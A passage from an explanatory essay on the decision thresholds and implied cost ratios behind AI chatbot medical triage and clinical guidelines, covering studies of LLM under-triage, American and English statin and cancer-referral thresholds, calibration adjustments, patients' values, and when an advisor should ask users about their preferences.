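| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Share under-triaged | 17% | 50% | 21% |

Letting the models write freely instead of choosing a letter, with the patient's words unchanged, raised the measured rate of under-triage from 21% to 50%, but this increase overstates how unsafe the written advice was. For the ketoacidosis patient without test results, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones immediately, being seen the same day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't measure them. The classifiers scored this as "within 24 to 48 hours". Across all 60 vignettes, 60% of the written answers made emergency care conditional on information the model hadn't been given. A conditional plan has no single threshold and postpones the decision until the probability is clearer, which may be better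 advice than either fixed option if the patient can do the check quickly.

The effect can also go the other way. In an earlier experiment by Fraile Navarro and colleagues with a different asthma case, three models each recommended emergency care in all 25 of their written answers. When they had to answer with a letter, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department 4 times out of 25, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. Two Claude models chose it every time in both formats. The models generated a new response for each format, so these comparisons can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored. They do show that a threshold inferred from a model's answers depends on both the model and the question format.

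### Recovering an implied cost ratio

Even with a fixed format, a model may miss an emergency because it underestimated the risk, or because it estimated the risk well but applied a high threshold. Yamin and colleagues designed their triage study to distinguish between these explanations, using vignettes that Ramaswamy and colleagues had released. The study's method requires only sending prompts to a model and reading its replies.

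The researchers first ask the model for a probability. One vignette describes a 58-year-old ex-smoker who passed red urine once that morning, without pain, and now feels fine. They ask for the probability that he needs emergency care now, as a single number between 0 and 1. The prompt mentions no costs or decision, so that the number reflects the model's assessment of the facts. In a separate conversation, they give the model the same description and ask whether he should go to the emergency department, yes or no. Using separate conversations stops the model from adjusting one answer to fit the other.

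Repeating this for every vignette gives a list of pairs, each with a probability and a decision. A perfectly consistent model would switch from no to yes exactly at its threshold. Real models are less tidy, so the researchers fit a logistic choice model, which assumes that a yes becomes gradually more likely as acting becomes the better option. In terms of the costs defined earlier, it can be written as

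log-odds of acting = k × [p × C_FN − (1 − p) × C_FP]

The expression in brackets is the expected cost of waiting minus the expected cost of acting, and k measures how sharply the decisions respond to the difference. Multiplying out gives a straight line in p, with intercept a = −k × C_FP and slope b = k × (C_FP + C_FN). A yes and a no are equally likely where the line crosses zero:

t = −a / b = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

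This is the decision threshold, and the implied cost ratio is (1 − t) / t. The factor k cancels out, so the method recovers only the ratio of the costs, not their size.

If a model's fitted intercept is −2 and its slope is 20, the threshold is 10% and the implied cost ratio is 9:1. Its decision would be yes for 27% of patients whose risk it estimates at 5%, half of those at 10%, and 88% of those at 20%. With a much flatter slope, the decisions would hardly depend on the stated probabilities, and the ratio would mean little. Yamin and colleagues checked for this by counting how often each model's decisions matched the rule inferred from them. Agreement was generally between 80% and 100%, so a single ratio describes most of the decisions.

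The method compares a model's decisions with the model's own probabilities, so it doesn't require knowing which patients were ill. The researchers could therefore use all 1,248 cases, including the borderline ones on which physicians were unsure.

The recovered ratio is also only as meaningful as the model's stated probabilities, and most of the models were poorly calibrated. A model that says yes whenever it puts the risk at 30% or more has a recovered ratio of 2.3:1. But if only 10% of the patients it puts at 30% turn out to need emergency care, the ratio in practice is 9:1. Someone choosing an advisor for patients should care mainly about the second ratio, because it reflects what the advice does, while the first describes how the model turns its stated beliefs into advice. Measuring the second ratio requires cases with known outcomes.

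### What the defaults were

Like Ramaswamy and colleagues, Yamin and colleagues excluded the borderline cases from their main comparison, leaving 576 cases, 64 of them emergencies. They compared ChatGPT Health's published decisions with those of models they tested themselves, including GPT-5-mini, the small model on which ChatGPT Health reportedly ran.

| System, with no costs stated | Emergencies sent to the emergency department | Non-emergencies sent there |
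|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | 48% | About 10% |
| Other models in the comparison | 94–100% | 12–28% |

ChatGPT Health caught 31 emergencies and raised about 51 false alarms. The other models caught between 60 and 64 emergencies and raised between 61 and 143 false alarms. Even a model with the fewest catches and the most false alarms in those ranges would have caught 29 more emergencies than ChatGPT Health and raised about 92 more false alarms, or about three extra false alarms for each extra emergency caught. Anyone who thinks a missed emergency is more than about three times as bad as a needless trip to hospital should therefore prefer any of the other models to ChatGPT Health as tested.

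The models' probabilities ranked the cases very well, with an area under the ROC curve between 0.95 and 0.99 on the 576 cases, and between 0.88 and 0.94 when the researchers added the textbook cases and counted the borderline ones as emergencies. Models that rank patients almost equally well can still give very different advice, and Yamin and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the models' implied cost ratios.

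Those ratios varied with the model and its reasoning level, a setting that controls how much it works through a problem before answering. The researchers tested six models from the GPT, Claude and DeepSeek families at three levels each. All the defaults gave more weight to missed emergencies than to needless referrals, by amounts ranging from moderate to strong. A patient with an 8% risk, whose break-even ratio is 11.5, could therefore get opposite advice from two models that agree on the risk, or from one model after someone changes its reasoning level to save money. Nobody could have predicted these defaults from the models' descriptions, and a company that replaces one model with another may change the threshold without knowing it.

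The researchers then stated the costs by telling the models in plain language how many times worse one error was than the other, using seven ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. With a ratio of 5:1 or 10:1, GPT-5-mini sent roughly 50% more of the true emergencies to hospital without any increase in needless referrals. It is unclear from the paper whether this is a relative increase, which would raise a starting rate of 48% to 72%, or an increase of 50 percentage points, which would raise it to 98%. On the larger set of cases the improvement was about 30%, with slightly more needless referrals.

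With reasoning switched on, the GPT and DeepSeek models came close to the stated ratio over most of the range, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly adjusted without reasoning. The two Claude models adjusted in the right direction at every level but not far enough, especially at the extremes. Stating the ratio as a probability threshold had much the same effect. Studies of whether models act on costs in other settings have found less uniform results.

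### How much of the failure was the threshold?

Yamin and colleagues conclude that an implicit preference against referral explains much, but not all, of ChatGPT Health's under-triage. ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed at the same false alarm rate. Its operating point therefore lies below GPT-5-mini's ROC curve, a shortfall that the choice of threshold can't explain.

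A ROC curve with the usual bowed shape and an area of 0.95 must reach at least 75% sensitivity at a false alarm rate of 10%, but ChatGPT Health reached only 48%. A system that used GPT-5-mini's probabilities consistently would thus have caught at least 48 of the 64 emergencies with the same number of false alarms, while ChatGPT Health caught 31. On this estimate, at least 17 of ChatGPT Health's 33 misses had some cause other than the threshold. When a cost ratio was stated, GPT-5-mini caught many more emergencies with no more false alarms. A lower threshold normally increases false alarms too, so this suggests that the instruction made GPT-5-mini's decisions more consistent with its probabilities as well as more cautious.

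The paper's claim that ChatGPT Health put saving resources ahead of safety is also doubtful. A system that did so would have a cost ratio below 1:1 and a threshold above 50%, so most of the patients it sent to hospital should have been emergencies. Only 31 of about 82 (38%) were. Of the roughly 494 it didn't send, 7% were emergencies. If its risk estimates were right on average and it applied one threshold, that threshold was between 7% and 38%, which corresponds to a cost ratio between 14:1 and 1.6:1. The ratio could be below 1:1 only if the chatbot overestimated the risk of the patients it sent to hospital. Its risk estimates would settle the question, but nobody has them.

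The comparison is also weak because the systems answered different questions. ChatGPT Health chose from four levels of care, including a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours. Yamin and colleagues asked their models only whether the patient should go to the emergency department now. A model that would have picked the doctor's visit had to choose between the emergency department and no emergency care, which may have pushed it towards yes. The six models that Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested with the original four-level prompt caught 83% of the same emergencies, well above 48% but below the 94–100% in the yes-or-no test. The models in the two tests were mostly different, so the format is only one possible reason for the gap.

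All these figures come from a narrow range of cases. Sixteen versions of one asthma patient aren't independent cases, so the high ROC areas in the main comparison show only that the models could tell four emergencies from 32 other vignettes. The larger set is broader, but it still consists of tidy written cases, whereas real users leave things out, misdescribe their symptoms and answer follow-up questions.

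Yamin and colleagues also couldn't reproduce the product, because OpenAI hasn't published the instructions and safeguards it added to the model, and the version that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested is no longer available. GPT-5-mini's decisions agreed with the published ones better than any other model's did, which supports using it as a stand-in, but it isn't the same system. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a new version in July, running on newer models that the company says are better at recognising when someone may need urgent care. Fewer missed referrals could result from better ranking or just from a lower threshold, and distinguishing between the two would also require the rate of needless referrals.

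### Where the defaults could come from

Before anyone had measured these ratios, *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily a model's advice could shift with the values in its prompt. The example was a 14-year-old boy who was short, but not unusually so, and whose parents might want growth hormone for him. He scored 8 on a hormone test, below the cut-off of 10 for a normal result in the United States but above the cut-off of 7 in many other countries, so even the diagnosis depended on a threshold. Treatment would mean about two years of daily injections and a small risk of side effects, and it might add 2 cm to his height or nothing. The researchers gave GPT-4 the same facts and told it to answer as the boy's doctor, insurance company or parents, and its advice differed with the role.

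This demonstration used a single case, and GPT-4 wasn't asked for probabilities. The insurer's version of GPT-4 might have judged the treatment less likely to work or given less weight to the boy's height. Asking about the probability and the decision separately would have distinguished these explanations.

When nobody assigns a role, the default threshold has to come from somewhere else, such as the model's training. Yu and colleagues list the points at which people's values can enter a language model: developers choose the text it first trains on, contractors write example answers, and raters rank the model's own answers so that further training can favour the ones they prefer. Only about 40 contractors did this writing and ranking for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. None of these people need to state a cost ratio to affect the threshold. If raters dislike an answer that misses a heart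 attack more than one that sends someone to hospital for indigestion, the training will reward a lower threshold for sending people to hospital.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) says that more than 260 physicians have reviewed over 700,000 example responses, and that their feedback becomes scoring criteria, which include "appropriate escalation". The word "appropriate" implies a cost ratio without stating it. A scoring guide that deducts ten points for a missed emergency and one for a needless referral would favour a threshold of about 9%, while equal deductions would favour 50%. Such criteria plausibly shape the models' default thresholds, but the published evidence doesn't link any model's implied ratio to them.

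Medical writing is another plausible source, though this too is conjecture. Protocols for strokes, sepsis and heart attacks are designed to allow many false alarms, and models' training data presumably includes a lot of advice based on them. That might explain why ChatGPT Health did better on textbook emergencies than on a worsening asthma attack, though the textbook cases may simply have been easier to recognise.

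The evidence is firmer that training doesn't completely determine the default threshold. The same model had different implied ratios at different reasoning levels. Instructions also matter. In a single run of the re-test, Fraile Navarro and colleagues told GPT-5.3 Instant to reason like a frontline clinician and to consider the seriousness of a condition separately from how soon the patient had to be seen. It reached 90% accuracy, compared with 74% to 87% in the other formats. The hidden instructions in a commercial product could plausibly shift its threshold in a similar way.

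Part of a model's default threshold may arise when it gives its answer. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) studied three small open models as they processed the 60 vignettes. They trained a simple classifier to detect from a model's internal activity whether a case might need emergency care. Using activity on the patient's description, the classifier separated the cases almost perfectly (areas under the ROC curve of 0.95 to 1.00), whether the model was about to write freely or choose a letter. The signal was weaker when the model chose its letter, and the strongest measured influences at that point came from the multiple-choice instructions. The medical signals the researchers tracked there were inactive, but they tracked only three per layer, and others may have carried the information. If larger models work similarly, part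 of what looks like a preference about costs could be a side effect of the answer format.

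## Can the advisor borrow a clinical guideline's threshold?

Nobody seems to have chosen the default thresholds of language models, so there are no reasons to look up. An obvious substitute is a threshold from a clinical guideline, because a panel of experts has decided at what risk doctors should treat or refer patients and has usually published its reasons. Panels draw on trials of the treatment, economic models, estimates of how many patients clinics can handle, and their own judgement, in proportions that vary a lot. The panel that set the newest American threshold for statins relied heavily on trial results, while the one that set England's threshold for urgent cancer referral relied mostly on judgement.

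### The American threshold for statins

Statins lower cholesterol and make heart attacks and strokes less likely. For people who have had neither, American doctors decide whether to prescribe a statin mainly by the estimated risk of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. Khan and Eaton, in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, summarise the 2026 guideline from the American College of Cardiology, the American Heart Association and other societies. The guideline recommends a statin at a risk of 5% or higher, and describes one as reasonable from 3% after the doctor and patient have discussed it.

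Guideline Central's *Dyslipidemia 2026* (2026), a pocket version of the guideline, shows the calculation behind the 3%. A moderate dose prevents about 35% of heart attacks and strokes, and over ten years it causes one extra case of diabetes for every 100 people treated. If r is the ten-year risk, the drug prevents as many events as it causes cases of diabetes when

0.35 × r = 0.01, so r = 2.9%

A high dose prevents 45% of events but causes one case of diabetes for every 33 people, which moves the crossing point to about 7%. Djulbegovic and colleagues proposed this rule for preventive treatment.

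The calculation counts a case of diabetes as exactly as bad as a heart attack or stroke, which is a value judgement. The panel acknowledged that the two aren't equally severe. If a heart attack or stroke were three times as bad, the crossing point for a moderate dose would fall to about 1%. But the calculation also leaves out muscle pain, the price of the drug and the nuisance of a daily pill, all of which would raise the threshold. MDedge's *Did statin decision making just get harder*, a commentary on the earlier American thresholds, says that statins reduce risk by only 20% to 25%, which would put the crossing point at 4% to 5%. It calls those earlier thresholds arbitrary and a matter of opinion. That would be too harsh a description of the 3% threshold, because anyone can check the arithmetic, although the equal weighting of diabetes and heart attacks is an opinion.

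The panel also chose its cut-offs because they roughly match the old risk categories on a new scale, and because a 3% threshold on that scale selects about as many people as 5% did on the old one, as Guideline Central notes. Keeping the number of patients steady avoids disruption, but it justifies the new threshold only if the old one was right.

By the formula (1 − t) / t, a 3% threshold implies a cost ratio of 32:1, and a 5% threshold implies 19:1. For a preventive drug, a false negative means not treating someone who would go on to have a heart attack or stroke, but treatment would have prevented only about a third of those events. To justify the 3% threshold, a heart attack or stroke must therefore be about 95 times as bad as ten years of treatment. To justify the 5% threshold, it must be about 57 times as bad.

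### What happened when the risk equation changed

Until 2026 the American guidelines used the pooled cohort equations to estimate risk and recommended statins at a risk of 7.5% or higher. *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines* reports that those equations overestimated the risk of today's patients by 40% to 80%. In 2023 the American Heart Association introduced replacements called PREVENT, based on more than three million recent patients. The new equations rank people by risk about as well as the old ones but give risks 40% to 50% lower for the same person.

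Researchers have estimated what would happen if doctors adopted PREVENT and kept the old threshold. *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines* (Diao, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) cites two national analyses in which 14 to 17 million fewer Americans would receive or qualify for statins. Fewer than 0.5% of patients would have moved to a higher risk category, according to Cardiovascular Business' *New CVD risk calculator could end statin therapy eligibility for millions*. The same article reports that about 107,000 more heart attacks and strokes would be expected over ten years, some of them from lost blood pressure treatment, along with nearly 58,000 fewer cases of diabetes. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility by Subgroup* found that the switch cut eligibility by 78% among patients at primary care clinics in Tennessee who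 were not already taking statins.

The old threshold had compensated for the old equations' overestimates of risk. The patients had not become healthier, and nobody had decided that heart attacks mattered less. If the equations overestimated risk by 40% to 80%, a patient scored at 7.5% had a true risk of roughly 4.2% to 5.4%. The cost ratio in practice was therefore between 18:1 and 23:1, although the formula gives 12:1 for a threshold of 7.5%. The new threshold of 5% implies 19:1, which falls within that range. On this reading, the 2026 panel kept the same values when it lowered the threshold, and a hospital that adopted PREVENT but still used 7.5% would have changed its values by accident.

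Diao and colleagues separated the two effects for adults aged 30 to 79. Switching to PREVENT at the old threshold removed 10.4 million people from those receiving or recommended statins, and lowering the threshold to 5% brought back 7.4 million, a net loss of 3 million. *Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations* identified 506 people in a long-running American heart study who would lose their recommendation under the new rules. Of these, 25 (4.9%) had a heart attack, stroke or similar event. That rate is almost exactly the 5% threshold, where treating and waiting are about equally good by the panel's own standard.

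The result reverses if one counts everyone for whom a statin is "reasonable" under the guideline. By that count, Diao and colleagues find 20.8 million more people than under the equivalent 2018 criteria, and ACC's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) reports an estimate of nearly 25 million. Most of the increase comes from a new criterion that covers people aged 30 to 59 with a thirty-year risk of at least 10%. An advisor that borrows a threshold from this guideline has to copy the strength of the recommendation too, because whether the guideline expanded treatment depends on whether one counts people for whom a statin is "recommended" or everyone for whom it is "reasonable".

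### How a budget enters a threshold

Other countries have chosen different thresholds. In its 2023 guideline, England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) set the threshold for offering a statin at a ten-year risk of 10%, estimated with the British calculator QRISK3. Doctors may still prescribe a statin below 10% if the patient has an informed preference for treatment. German statutory insurance used to pay for statins for people without existing disease only if their risk was above 20%, according to *Statins for primary prevention of cardiovascular disease in Germany*.

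Part of such differences can come from money. Health economists measure benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. Let c be the cost of treating one person, λ the amount the health system will pay for one QALY, h the QALYs that a treated person loses to side effects, e the proportion of events that the drug prevents, and q the QALYs lost in each event. Ignoring later savings on hospital care, treatment is worth its cost when the risk exceeds

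t = (c / λ + h) / (e × q)

Suppose ten years of treatment costs €1,000 and its side effects take away 0.01 QALYs, while the drug prevents 35% of events that each take away 3 QALYs. A system that pays up to €20,000 for a QALY should treat patients whose risk is above 5.7%, and one that pays up to €50,000 should treat those above 2.9%, even though the patients and the drug are the same. The German study estimated that lowering the threshold to 7.5% would cost between €410 and €2,100 per QALY, depending on age, and judged this cost-effective at every age. So poor value for money is a weak argument for keeping the old 20% threshold.

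### England's 3% rule for suspected cancer

In England, a family doctor (GP) can urgently refer a patient with possible cancer symptoms to a specialist. NICE's *Suspected cancer* (2015) based these referrals on a positive predictive value of 3%, meaning that at least 3 in 100 patients with the symptoms have cancer. Among 100 people at exactly 3%, urgent referral speeds up 3 diagnoses and sends 97 people without cancer for investigation. The implied cost ratio is 97 / 3, so delaying one cancer diagnosis counts as about 32 times as bad as investigating one person without cancer.

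NICE's earlier recommendations had no common threshold. For bowel cancer, they covered both diarrhoea, where the risk of cancer was below 1%, and iron-deficiency anaemia in men, where it was above 10%. If those risks had been deliberate thresholds, the first would have implied that a missed cancer was more than 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and the second that it was less than 9 times as bad. Few of the old recommendations corresponded to a risk below 5%, and the panel wanted a lower threshold so that more patients would be diagnosed early.

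Patients' views were central to the panel's choice. Economics contributed little because the panel found no strong studies. It weighed earlier diagnosis against the side effects of investigations, anxiety and the cost of more tests, and agreed that a 3% threshold would not overwhelm the clinics. It considered a different threshold for the deadliest cancers but rejected this because there was little evidence that finding many of them earlier would help. That reasoning is consistent with the four-cost formula. For children and young people, who have more years of life to gain, the panel used a threshold "significantly below" 3% without naming a figure.

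*NICE has missed a key opportunity to improve early cancer diagnosis*, an article in the GPs' magazine Pulse, complained that the panel had given no cogent argument for 3% and should have used a more sophisticated assessment of risk. NICE's later *Appendix B stakeholder consultation comments table* describes the threshold as a pragmatic consensus that stakeholders found broadly reasonable. The panel's reasons explain why it chose a threshold below 5%, but not why it chose 3% in particular.

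The guideline could perhaps have gone to 2%, which implies a ratio of 49:1. *The impact of changing risk thresholds on the number of people* used 2016 English primary care records to estimate the extra demand from lower thresholds. Only 8% more consultations reached a risk of 2% than reached 3%, but more than twice as many reached 1%. So limited capacity is a much stronger reason to reject a 1% threshold than a 2% one.

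### When a threshold can be borrowed

Converted to cost ratios, the thresholds look easy to compare:

| Decision | Threshold | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent cancer referral, England | 3% now | 32:1 |
| Statin reasonable, US 2026 | 3% over ten years | 32:1 |
| Statin recommended, US 2026 | 5% over ten years | 19:1 |
| Statin recommended, US 2018 | 7.5% over ten years | 12:1 |
| Statin offered, England 2023 | 10% over ten years | 9:1 |
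| Statin covered, Germany's former rule | 20% over ten years | 4:1 |

The comparison is misleading because "8%" can refer to different outcomes over different periods. In England, an 8% chance that a patient already has cancer warrants an urgent referral. American doctors should recommend a statin to someone whose risk of a heart attack or stroke within ten years is 8% on PREVENT. An 8% risk on QRISK3 is below the English threshold for statins, but QRISK3 also counts angina and minor strokes, which are excluded from the PREVENT figure used for these decisions. And 8% over thirty years is below the American thirty-year threshold of 10%. An advisor can borrow a threshold only if its probability refers to the same outcome over the same period.

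The advisor must also be advising on the same action as the guideline. The 3% rule tells a GP when to make an urgent referral, whereas a chatbot user usually wants to know whether to see a GP, which calls for a lower threshold. NICE made the same distinction when it chose not to apply the 3% rule to blood tests and chest X-rays that GPs can order themselves. For a chatbot, 3% is best treated as an upper limit on the threshold, because a person whose risk of cancer is above 3% should certainly see a doctor, and many people below it should too.

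NICE also assumed that a GP had already taken a history, examined the patient and often run simple blood tests. People who type the same symptom into a chatbot have had none of this, and may well have a lower risk of cancer. NICE applied its threshold to group averages. If a symptom carries an average risk of 3%, some people with it will have a risk of 1% and others 6%, and an advisor that estimates individual risks would refer only some of them. Nicholson, Funston and colleagues (2025) ask *Is now the time to rethink risk thresholds in cancer referral guidelines?* because researchers have developed many other ways of estimating cancer risk in the past decade.

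An advisor who uses a risk threshold for a treatment also assumes that everyone at a given risk benefits equally. *From Risk Markers to Preventive Action* describes research in which some lower-risk people could expect at least as much benefit from a statin as others at higher risk. If two people both have a 4% risk, one because of age and the other because of high cholesterol, the one with high cholesterol may benefit more. The American guideline partly allows for this by treating high cholesterol as a separate reason for a statin.

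The last condition is calibration, and the statin episode shows why it matters. A threshold should be used only with the risk model the panel chose it for. If a language model can run PREVENT, it should ask for the person's age, blood pressure, cholesterol and other inputs and do so, rather than apply the 5% threshold to its own guess at ten-year risk from the conversation. If it has no such calculator, its developers need to show that its probabilities match observed rates near the threshold.

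### Adjusting the threshold for a miscalibrated model

If the developers know which way the model errs, they can correct the probabilities, or move the threshold as the American panel did. Often they know only how large the error could be. For that situation, Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, choose the threshold whose worst possible regret is smallest. Regret is the net benefit lost by using one threshold instead of the best one in hindsight.

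Suppose the guideline's threshold is 5% and the model estimates a patient's risk at 4%. If the estimate can be off by up to 3 percentage points, the true risk lies between 1% and 7%. The loss from a wrong decision is proportional to the distance between the true risk and the threshold. Treating could be wrong by up to 4 points and waiting by only 2, so the patient should wait. If the estimate can be off by up to 7 points, the true risk lies between 0% and 11%, since it can't be negative. Treating could then be wrong by up to 5 points and waiting by 6, so the patient should have the treatment, even though the estimated risk is below the threshold.

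In general, let t be the guideline's threshold and α the largest possible error at any predicted risk. For thresholds up to 50% and errors no larger than that, the adjusted threshold is

- t, if α is no larger than t
- 2t − α, if α is between t and 2t
- 0, if α is 2t or more

An error of 7 points lowers a threshold of 5% to 3%, and an error of 10 points lowers it to zero, so everyone gets treatment. Thresholds close to 100% move up in the same way. If the developers know only the average error, the adjustment is more abrupt. An average error of 5.2 points would reduce a threshold of 5% to about 1%.

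Rothblum and Yona tested the method on 2,159 patients with traumatic brain injury, 23% of whom died within six months. Adjusting for the average error helped when the model was trained on few patients, but assuming a large error did more harm than good when it was trained on many. Adjusting for the average error also helped with patients who had been short of oxygen, for whom the model was badly calibrated. At some thresholds, using the model for these patients was worse than treating everyone or no one, and the adjustment largely removed this harm. Adjusting for the largest error often made decisions worse, because a few bad predictions at high risks changed the treatment of everyone at low risk.

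These results suggest using the method as a stopgap. Guideline thresholds are often so low that a modest error reduces them to zero. The advisor then refers everybody, regardless of their estimated risk. The small model in *MedJev* overestimated the risk of death by an average of 28.6 points, so the formula would reduce every threshold below 14% to zero. Correcting the model with 50 local cases would be far more useful than using such a cautious threshold.

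### The objection from patients' values

A perfectly calibrated advisor that met all these conditions would still face an objection from Birch and colleagues. Their example is software that reads mammograms and recommends recalling a woman whenever her probability of cancer exceeds a fixed level. Women weigh a missed cancer against an unnecessary biopsy differently, so with a single level, some of them are recalled or not according to values they don't hold. Letting a radiologist overrule the software doesn't solve this if nobody asks what the woman wants.

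Birch and colleagues would accept software that gives the probability to the clinician and patient, or software that adjusts its recommendation to the patient's values, perhaps using a questionnaire. They also surveyed American patient-advocacy groups. Most respondents worried that a threshold would hide uncertainty from them, and most worried that software or clinicians would handle that uncertainty without considering their preferences. Members of advocacy groups may care more about taking part in decisions than most patients do, but the argument holds as long as some patients weigh the errors differently and would want a say.

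The best reply is that a guideline's threshold comes from a public process, unlike a number that a programmer picks in private. NICE's *Updated Developing NICE guidelines manual for consultation* sets out principles that require independent committees with at least two lay members, regular consultation, and updates when new evidence appears. People can also challenge a published threshold, as critics in *Pulse* did with NICE's 3%. A published default treats people with the same risk alike, whereas a language model's threshold can shift with its reasoning level. It is also ready for use in an emergency, when a patient with crushing chest pain has no time to answer a questionnaire about risk.

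This reply justifies having a default. Birch and colleagues concede that there must be a "sensible default decision threshold", because some patients have no preferences about the errors or don't want to share them, and many have never heard of overdiagnosis. But choosing the threshold fairly doesn't make it right for someone who disagrees with it. A patient who considers a delayed cancer diagnosis 50 times as bad as a needless referral should want a referral once the risk reaches 2%, whatever the committee decided. NICE doesn't make its current guideline mandatory and asks professionals to take account of each patient's needs, preferences and values, so an advisor that applied the 3% threshold rigidly would be stricter than the guideline.

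Birch and colleagues therefore have the stronger case when there is time to talk, the consequences fall mainly on the patient, and reasonable cost ratios lead to different advice. Statins for someone with a PREVENT risk of 4% are a clear example, and the American guideline leaves that decision to a discussion between doctor and patient. Recall after a borderline mammogram is another. The public default is better in emergencies and for patients who have no view or prefer not to give one. The case for it is also strong when the consequences fall on other people. If urgent appointments are scarce, a very anxious patient with a risk of 0.5% may take one from someone with a risk of 5%, and personal values alone can't settle who should have it.

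A default also affects cautious and relaxed patients differently. A relaxed patient who is told to see a doctor can stay at home if they think the risk is too small, but a cautious patient who is told to wait may never learn that the risk was 2.5% and the threshold 3%, and so has no reason to object. An advisor using a guideline's threshold should therefore state both the probability and the threshold, especially when it recommends waiting because the risk is just below the threshold.

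### Where guidelines run out

Many people who consult a chatbot have complaints for which no guideline gives a threshold. Tiredness, for example, can be a sign of many cancers but rarely carries a 3% risk of any one of them. NICE dealt with this by adding up the risks across cancers, which is legitimate because few people have two cancers at once. It then looked closely at any symptom whose total reached 2%, since missing studies probably made the totals too low. An advisor could add up its own probabilities in the same way. Four cancers at 1% each make 4%, which is above the 3% threshold. The method works only if the conditions call for the same action, so it can't combine a possible cancer with a possible heart attack.

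Even within cancer, NICE found little or no evidence from primary care for several types, and it gave no number for children. An advisor could use 32:1 as a starting point for a related decision, but this would be its developers' judgement, and they shouldn't present it as NICE's.

Guidelines also conflict. Before 2026, the main American heart societies recommended statins from a 7.5% risk, while the US Preventive Services Task Force chose 10%. It makes more sense for the advisor to use the guideline that applies where the person will receive care, with the risk calculator it specifies, than to average the two into a threshold that no panel had defended. The advisor should mention the disagreement if another current guideline would change the advice. Where two guidelines apply in the same place, the range between their thresholds is a reasonable sign that the decision depends on the patient's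 values.

Budgets are harder to adjust for. A limit on appointments is a good reason for a higher threshold if the person will use the same clinics, but a poor one if they live in another country or will pay for a private test. In those cases the advisor would need to remove the budget's effect from the threshold. It can't do this for the 3% rule, because NICE never stated how much of the number came from capacity and how much from harm to patients. A user outside England may therefore get a threshold that is higher because of a shortage of appointments they don't face.

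## Should the advisor ask the user, and what should it ask?

An advisor can fit its advice to a patient who disagrees with a guideline's threshold only if it learns that patient's values. Asking is the obvious way to learn them, but it takes effort and delays the advice, and for many people the answer would not change the advice.

*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for deciding when to ask. The advisor considers every preference the user might reasonably have and works out which actions would be acceptable under each one. If one action is acceptable under all of them, the advisor should act without asking. If every preference allows some action but no action suits them all, it should ask a pivotal question, meaning one whose possible answers lead to different advice. If no action meets the user's requirements, learning more about preferences won't help, and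 the advisor should suggest relaxing a requirement. For example, no action can satisfy a user who wants to be certain that a lump is harmless but refuses any test.

When the advice is to act or wait, the unknown preference is the cost ratio. If reasonable people's ratios run from 5:1 to 50:1, their thresholds run from 16.7% down to 2%, so the advisor needs to ask only people whose probability lies between those two thresholds.

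| Probability | Break-even cost ratio | Advice at 5:1 | Advice at 50:1 | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 199 | Wait | Wait | No |
| 8% | 11.5 | Wait | Act | Yes |
| 40% | 1.5 | Act | Act | No |

Somebody has to choose the range, and that choice determines whom the advisor has to ask. With a range of 1:1 to 99:1, it would have to ask everyone whose risk is between 1% and 50%. Some people in surveys accept thousands of false alarms to find one cancer. If the range included them, the advisor could almost never tell a low-risk person to wait without asking first.

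### Putting the question into words

The advisor doesn't need the 8% patient's exact cost ratio. It only needs to know whether a miss is more or less than about 12 times as bad as a false alarm. Few people could answer that question as it stands, but the same trade-off can be put in terms of visits to the doctor:

"About 8 in 100 people with symptoms like yours have something serious. So if 12 or 13 people like you saw a doctor this week, one would have an illness found early and the others would have gone for nothing. Given those odds, would you rather see a doctor this week or wait two weeks to see whether it clears up?"

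A person's ratio is above 11.5 if they would go and below it if they would wait. The advisor has to explain what a two-week delay would do to an ill person and what the visit would involve. Otherwise users will guess, and their answers will reflect mistaken beliefs about the illness as well as their values. "I don't know" is also useful, because it may mean that the person's ratio is close to 11.5. In that case going and waiting are about equally good for them, and a default will do little harm.

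### Is the answer worth the trouble of asking?

The shared-action rule treats all preferences in the range alike, however rare they are, and ignores the burden of the question. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, take both into account using a standard idea from decision theory. Let V_now be the expected value of the best action given what the advisor already knows. Let V_after be the expected value of the best action once the user has answered, averaged over the possible answers according to how likely they are. If c is the cost of asking, the advisor should ask when

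V_after − V_now > c

Suppose the advisor thinks a missed illness is equally likely to be 5, 10, 20 or 50 times as bad for the user as a false alarm. For the patient with an 8% chance of illness, acting has an average cost of 0.92 false alarms and waiting has an average cost of 1.70, so without asking, the advisor should recommend a visit. If it asks, it can tell people with the two lower ratios to wait, at average costs of 0.40 and 0.80, and send the other two groups to the doctor at 0.92 each. The overall average falls to 0.76, so asking saves 0.16 of a false alarm. If a needless visit is as bad as losing two hours, that saving is worth about 19 minutes, far longer than it takes to answer one question.

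| Probability | Best advice without asking | Value of asking, in false alarms | In minutes, if a false alarm costs two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Wait | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5% | Wait | 0.07 | 8 |
| 8% | Act | 0.16 | 19 |
| 15% | Act | 0.025 | 3 |
| 40% | Act | 0 | 0 |

The user's answer is worth nothing when the shared-action rule already settles the advice. At 15%, the advisor would still ask under the rule, but the answer is worth only three minutes because only the people at 5:1 would do better by waiting, and only slightly.

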